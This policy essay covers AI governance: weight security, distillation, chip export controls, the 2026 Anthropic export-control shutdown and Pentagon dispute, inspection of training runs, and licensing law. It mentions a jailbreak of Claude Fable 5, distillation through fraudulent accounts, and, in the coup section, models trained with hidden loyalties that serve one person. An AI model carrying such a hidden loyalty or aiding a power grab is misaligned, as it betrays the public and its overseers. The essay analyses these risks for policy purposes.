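Governments can impose these duties only on publishers, hosting sites and data centres within their reach. The EU's AI Act covers open models that pose systemic risk. The White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An American ban on publishing weights would leave Z.ai's models available from Chinese sites, and might encourage more foreign companies to build on them.

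An attacker who steals a closed model's weights gets the model without delay. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about two and a quarter hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing data from the servers holding the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used such limits.

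Insiders are also a danger. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies. Security rules and staff checks address theft directly and work regardless of what a foreign government decides. They are among the few controls that protect an American lead rather than reduce it.

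A rival can instead train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can respond by checking customers' identities and watching for unusual volumes of questions, but a copier that spreads its questions across many accounts is hard to distinguish from many separate customers. The FRONTIER Act's rule on models trained largely on another model's outputs would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

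Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that American models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer copying them gets few good answers to train on. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow open models' progress at hacking.

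The remaining route is training with less compute, which no security rule can stop. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error, so Moonshot got nearly the same general ability with about one-eleventh of the compute. A government can slow this by making chips scarce, but it would have to make them scarcer every year to keep the same ability out of reach.

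### Chips and the Megaspeed affair

Chips are easier to control than weights or ideas because they are physical objects that someone has to make and ship. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send chips above a certain performance level to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The department also keeps an Entity List of companies that exporters may not supply with covered goods without a licence.

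Smugglers get AI chips into China by buying them through companies in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese developers can also use chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres.

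Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and large Nvidia customer, had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it.

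The affair drew attention to chip sales that the government itself had allowed. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in a year. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China. Still, if the controls fail, the government will share the responsibility for having approved sales on this scale.

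The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to restrict chip rentals through overseas data centres, and put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List a week later. Members of both parties in Congress want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. As of 1 December, House leaders of both parties supported this, but the final text was unsettled. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where exported chips are.

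Checks on a chip's location could rely on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer and measures the time until the reply. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify their chips' locations.

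A location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A data centre in Malaysia could pass every check while training a model for a customer in Shanghai, so the government would also need to check the identity of anyone renting chips in large numbers.

It is hard to say how much the controls have achieved. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. The United States put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company still announced GLM-5.3 19 months later. Nvidia argues that export bans mainly help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market. Nvidia has billions of dollars in sales at stake, but its argument could still be right over a decade, though it matters less over the few months that defenders need for repairs.

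### Criminals, terrorists and the race with China

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival states have cooperated to keep from terrorists. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt used to head Google. When the paper was published, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold services to AI companies and the US military. They want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and make developers build in safeguards. They also expect states to deter one another from seizing control through superintelligence, because each could sabotage the others' projects.

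Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, replied that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to misuse. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year, but the cost of reaching a given AI ability keeps falling, so restrictions would have to cover more and more people. She would use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. The figures from 2026 support her, since governments held neither Z.ai nor Moonshot back for long, and the delay was useful mainly where somebody made repairs. However, her argument also gives governments a reason to protect the buffer, since theft of model weights would eliminate it.

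Three analysts at the research organisation RAND criticised the plan for mutual sabotage. They doubted that a state could recognise the decisive moment in a rival's project or be confident of stopping it, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war. This is a serious objection to deterrence, but it doesn't weaken the case for guarding weights or tracking chips.

President Trump and others fear that restraint would let China take the lead. The risk depends on the kind of restraint. A six-month halt to American training could erase most of the measured gap, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy. A rule that keeps a finished model from the general public reduces the American lead much less, because the company and the government can keep using the model, and a rule against theft doesn't reduce it at all.

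The opposing claim is that China has as much to fear from criminals as the United States does. This is partly true, because both countries' banks and hospitals rely on much of the same software. Z.ai says its models found flaws in Linux and in products from VMware and Apache, all used worldwide. But a state can tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners, as Russia has long done with ransomware gangs. Axios reports that in August the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents; Beijing has little reason to protect that target.

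The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivals can make a limited bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it in 1968 because each wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons, and both kept their own. An equivalent treaty for AI would let each state keep its strongest models but require developers to guard the weights and delay publication. Either side is more likely to agree to this than to give up the race. China could make such a delay compulsory, though its registration system for public chatbots wasn't designed for this.

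The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's AI agents broke into the other's hospitals without orders, but it does not limit what developers may build or publish.

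British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a broader, global compact, the Manchester Compact, when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. He told members of Parliament that it would rest on four "guardrails", including enough transparency for people to see when AI is going wrong and step in, prompt reports of incidents, and access for independent experts to monitor developers (Vanguard, 2026). The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but its agreements aren't legally binding, and these three guardrails wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a model's weights. Dario Amodei endorsed Burnham's call and said that the principle of human control "needs real mechanisms behind it".

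### What inspectors could see

A binding agreement would need some way to catch cheating. Suppose it limited training runs above 10²⁶ operations. With chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts. Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment of a site that size, and inspectors can count its chips and check its electricity use.

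They would find it harder to learn what the chips were doing, because a company needs thousands of chips to answer customers' questions as well as to train models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check the developer's account. These inspections would reveal a good deal about the training, which is a commercial secret, so each country would worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

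Small training runs are much easier to hide. By the same calculation, training Kimi K2.5 would have needed only about 1,700 chips for 100 days and 2.4 megawatts, as much power as many ordinary data centres use. Inspectors who could reliably detect the training of the next frontier model would probably miss a run that reproduced last year's, which may be good enough for a criminal.

States have signed agreements without inspectors before. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had none, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

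## Whether states can be trusted with the power

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one made by a company it dislikes, or demand a favour in return for approving it. In 2026 the Trump administration clashed with Anthropic twice, in February over how the Pentagon could use the company's models and in June over who could use two new ones. Congress had not passed a licensing law for AI, so officials used powers it had given them over sensitive exports and untrustworthy suppliers.

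### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's security researchers then reported a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and rents computers to it, but also sells its own AI.

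About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

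Lutnick gave no details of the danger in his letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described one jailbreak to the company, but only verbally. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It complied with the order but objected that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak could get it recalled.

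On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models, and it began restoring access the next day. Lutnick's post that day mentioned only Fable.

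The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its next model, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI replied that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", Gold reports.

### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as this. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

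The legal basis for this one was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a customer who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The department has also written that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology.

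The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company could train its own model on enough of the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology. He considers the order's legal basis at least plausible, but notes that export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. He adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

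Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that officials need clear permission from Congress before they decide such an important question. The Supreme Court had applied this principle, called the major questions doctrine, when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February. Lutnick reversed his decision a week after Legion sued, which removed the company's main grievance, so the court may never rule on whether he had the power.

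In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He wouldn't say whether Jassy had complained to the White House. He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order, and said no such review was required. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the path set out in Trump's June order. His answer suggests that the testing in Trump's order is much less voluntary than it is supposed to be.

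### Prompt protection, or licensing without rules

David Sacks presented the administration as protecting the public from a reckless company. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If this is right, officials faced a serious danger in a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and they had no law designed for such an emergency. They also lifted the order fairly quickly, and their request to OpenAI suggests they were worried about hacking ability in general, not only about Anthropic.

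The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF, a think tank partly funded by industry, describes something closer to licensing without rules. Officials gave their evidence verbally and settled the matter through private letters. They published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied them. Other developers therefore couldn't learn how to avoid a recall, and might tell the government less about their models' weaknesses.

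Some critics suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking capabilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order and said it vindicated his decision to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. American officials had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so they could have objected earlier.

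None of this proves retaliation. Outsiders haven't seen the demonstration and can't tell whether the jailbreak was dangerous, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the flaws minor. The officials may have been right about the danger and still have handled it badly. But even if they were right, the shutdown did harm because it also took the models away from people defending computer networks, as CEPA, a think tank on European policy, pointed out.

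### Two things the Pentagon couldn't use Claude for

The earlier dispute is much better documented, because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its records. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed military customers to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

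In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and on weapons that Claude would control by itself. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that surveillance law had been written before AI changed what was possible. American agencies can, for example, buy people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records, far more than an analyst could read, into files on everyone in a city.

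Hegseth argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had once suggested that officers call the company for an exception to its rules. Michael was right to worry about that, since a commander can't wait for a software company to respond. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty of others.

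On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on non-military work.

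If a Pentagon official had also controlled Anthropic's licence to train models, he could have made the same demand with far more leverage. Anthropic could survive losing a $200 million customer, but it couldn't operate without a licence. This is the strongest form of the worry about state control, and it applies to any government that both buys AI and decides who may build it.

### Two courts disagree

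On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had also violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process by not giving the company a chance to respond beforehand. The statute Hegseth had used covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and nothing suggested that Anthropic would. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any supplier it liked.

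She relied heavily on the government's own documents. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during a military operation. After the company showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government's lawyers cited the risk of a sabotaged update instead. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

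Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges wrote that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not because of the company's public statements.

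Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk because it enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. The majority's reading seems very broad. As National Law Review observes, it could cover an ordinary software company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that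 the full court would probably agree to it. While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from Hegseth's wider ban on contractors doing business with the company, and civilian agencies may use Anthropic's products.

### States build weapons too

Governments carry out many of the attacks that people want to prevent by controlling AI companies. Russian military hackers caused the Ukrainian blackouts and released NotPetya. NotPetya and the WannaCry worm, which disrupted English hospitals, both used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built. The agency had kept secret the flaw in Microsoft's software that the tool exploited, and Microsoft fixed it only in 2017, after somebody had stolen the tool.

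The NSA's director now decides which AI models are good enough at hacking for the government to test before release. Few organisations know more about hacking, but the agency also breaks into foreign computers and could use much of what a test found. Since 2017 the US government has published its process for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for spying. A similar public process for what the government learns from testing models would reduce the agency's conflict of interest, but not remove it.

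An "all lawful uses" standard restricts the military only as much as the law does, and no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve development. The department can rewrite this policy itself. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so a supplier can't add stricter limits by contract.

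International rules are weaker still. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on inhumane conventional weapons, and the UN secretary-general asked them to agree binding rules by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But the treaty talks work by consensus, so one military power can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. The expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Any treaty agreed there would bind only the countries that later ratified it, and no such treaty was in force in early December.

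There is more agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. A month later Congress made it US policy that AI shouldn't weaken the requirement for a human to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 shows why human control matters. Computers reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. But the Biden–Xi statement isn't binding, and it covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's mistaken warning is formally in control but may have little chance to notice the mistake.

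A domestic licensing law would bind the military only if legislators wrote it that way, and they usually haven't. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US Atomic Energy Act exempts the armed forces' own reactors from civilian licences. With a similar exemption, an AI licensing law would cover the model a company trains but perhaps not the version the Pentagon retrains in secret. The rules on dangerous pathogens are a better model, because they cover army laboratories. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, made the Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick stop work on listed pathogens after finding safety failures. An AI regulator could inspect how the Pentagon guards its model weights without controlling military operations.

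### A coup with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power or keep it illegally. Such a group has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the commandos they wanted to send against the Russian parliament wouldn't attack, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusals like that would matter much less if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials.

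Some invented numbers show how strong this check can be. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 500 go along is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. People influence one another, so the chances aren't independent in practice, but a plotter would still be much better off needing 20 people than 500.

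The paper focuses on three dangers. A head of government could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it works normally for everyone until the person it secretly serves needs it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The head of an AI company could attempt the second or third without any government's help.

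The argument assumes AI that can replace most of the people who keep a state running, including many manual workers. Today's models can't do that, but by the time they can, the leader who would have to accept limits on military AI may no longer be willing to.

The report doesn't settle whether states should control AI. Under a licensing system, independent inspectors could check a company's models for hidden loyalties, which nobody outside the company could otherwise do. But a state monopoly would almost inevitably give one group sole access to the most advanced AI. The report's proposed remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having governments buy from several developers, and giving more than one branch of government access to the strongest AI abilities.

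The appeals court's ruling in the Anthropic case makes the first of those remedies harder to use, at least in the Pentagon. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, a company that trains its model to refuse illegal orders could be taking a legal risk. Although the Pentagon asks only for lawful uses and so in principle couldn't object to such training, an official who gives an illegal order will usually insist that it is legal, and a designation could harm the company long before a court decides who was right.

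### Does free speech protect a model?

The US Constitution may limit licensing too. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that his source code was a form of expression, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, which American courts rarely allow. The majority objected that officials had no clear standards or firm deadlines, and that applicants had no proper way to challenge a refusal in court.

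The ruling never became binding precedent because the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules. But another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, so a developer could make a similar argument about publishing a model's weights.

The free-speech argument for releasing weights would be weaker than Bernstein's, because people can read source code but not a trillion weights, and most users download weights to run a program. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked copy-protected films, because the law targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. A rule that delayed the release of weights because tests showed a dangerous hacking ability would have a fair chance of surviving on the same grounds, but political tests like China's would almost certainly fail.

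Selling access to a closed model looks even less like publishing, though users do read the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from one of the president's main sanctions laws. However courts rule on that argument, Lutnick's letter had nearly all the faults the judges found in Bernstein's licence.

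### Would better rules have changed what happened in June?

Rasser, who works at a think tank founded by the former Google head Eric Schmidt, wants Congress to create an independent agency to review frontier models. After a credible warning, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result. A minor jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring.

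Published criteria would probably have helped most. For example, a rule could have let officials suspend a model only if a jailbreak gave attackers an ability they couldn't already get from other public models. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, while Sacks described something far more serious. Independent testers could have tried the demonstration on both models and probably had an answer within days. Without a criterion, nobody outside the negotiations knew which facts mattered. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats from the US House of Representatives asked, among other things, what would lead him to restore access and who would decide.

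If officials had been required to give written reasons, Anthropic would at least have known what to fix. Written reasons helped in the Pentagon case even though Michael wrote his after the decision, because Lin could compare them with his emails and see that they didn't match. A law should require officials to give reasons with the order, or within a day or two in an emergency, and stop them from substituting better ones later.

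Time limits would have done little to shorten the shutdown. It lasted 18 days, well within Rasser's 30-day limit and the roughly 45 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. Rasser's 72-hour check would have made more difference. The check would have ended on 15 June, and if the jailbreak had turned out to be minor, Fable could have been back more than two weeks earlier.

Suing might not have ended the June shutdown any sooner. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so Anthropic would have had to argue that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside his powers. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic got a temporary order from Lin in under three weeks, about as long as the June shutdown lasted, but waited almost six months for her final ruling. The appeals court took four weeks to refuse a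 temporary order. The court didn't want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges often defer to officials on national security, so a right to sue is worth much more when the statute specifies what the officials have to prove. The judicial test in Anthropic's draft bill would help with speed, because the government would need a judge's approval before suspending anything.

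Jassy took Amazon's warning to a cabinet secretary, and officials settled the matter in private. Under Rasser's plan for an independent agency, the warning would have gone to technical staff with a duty to check it. Kessler says that CAISI, the government's testing body, assesses frontier models, but the Commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, but the president might still be able to dismiss them early. Secure funding and published findings would therefore be safer protections. However, voters couldn't easily correct an independent agency that was too timid or too strict.

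Congress reacted quickly in June but had little effect. The four members gave Lutnick until 26 June to answer their 12 questions, and Kessler testified only after the order had ended. Requiring officials to inform Congress also achieves little by itself. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, he sent the committees the letters the law required but didn't describe what milder measures he had considered. If orders expired after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend them, officials would need its approval to keep them in force. This limit would be too slow to help in a case like Fable's, but it would stop a temporary order from becoming permanent without a vote.

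These protections would also do little if officials could use a different law. The FRONTIER Act would let officials keep their other powers over smaller risks, so a Commerce secretary could send another letter like the one of 12 June, call the danger serious but not catastrophic, and avoid the hearing, deadlines and written finding. To prevent this, Congress would have to bar officials from using export controls to cut off the public's access to a commercial model unless they follow the same steps.
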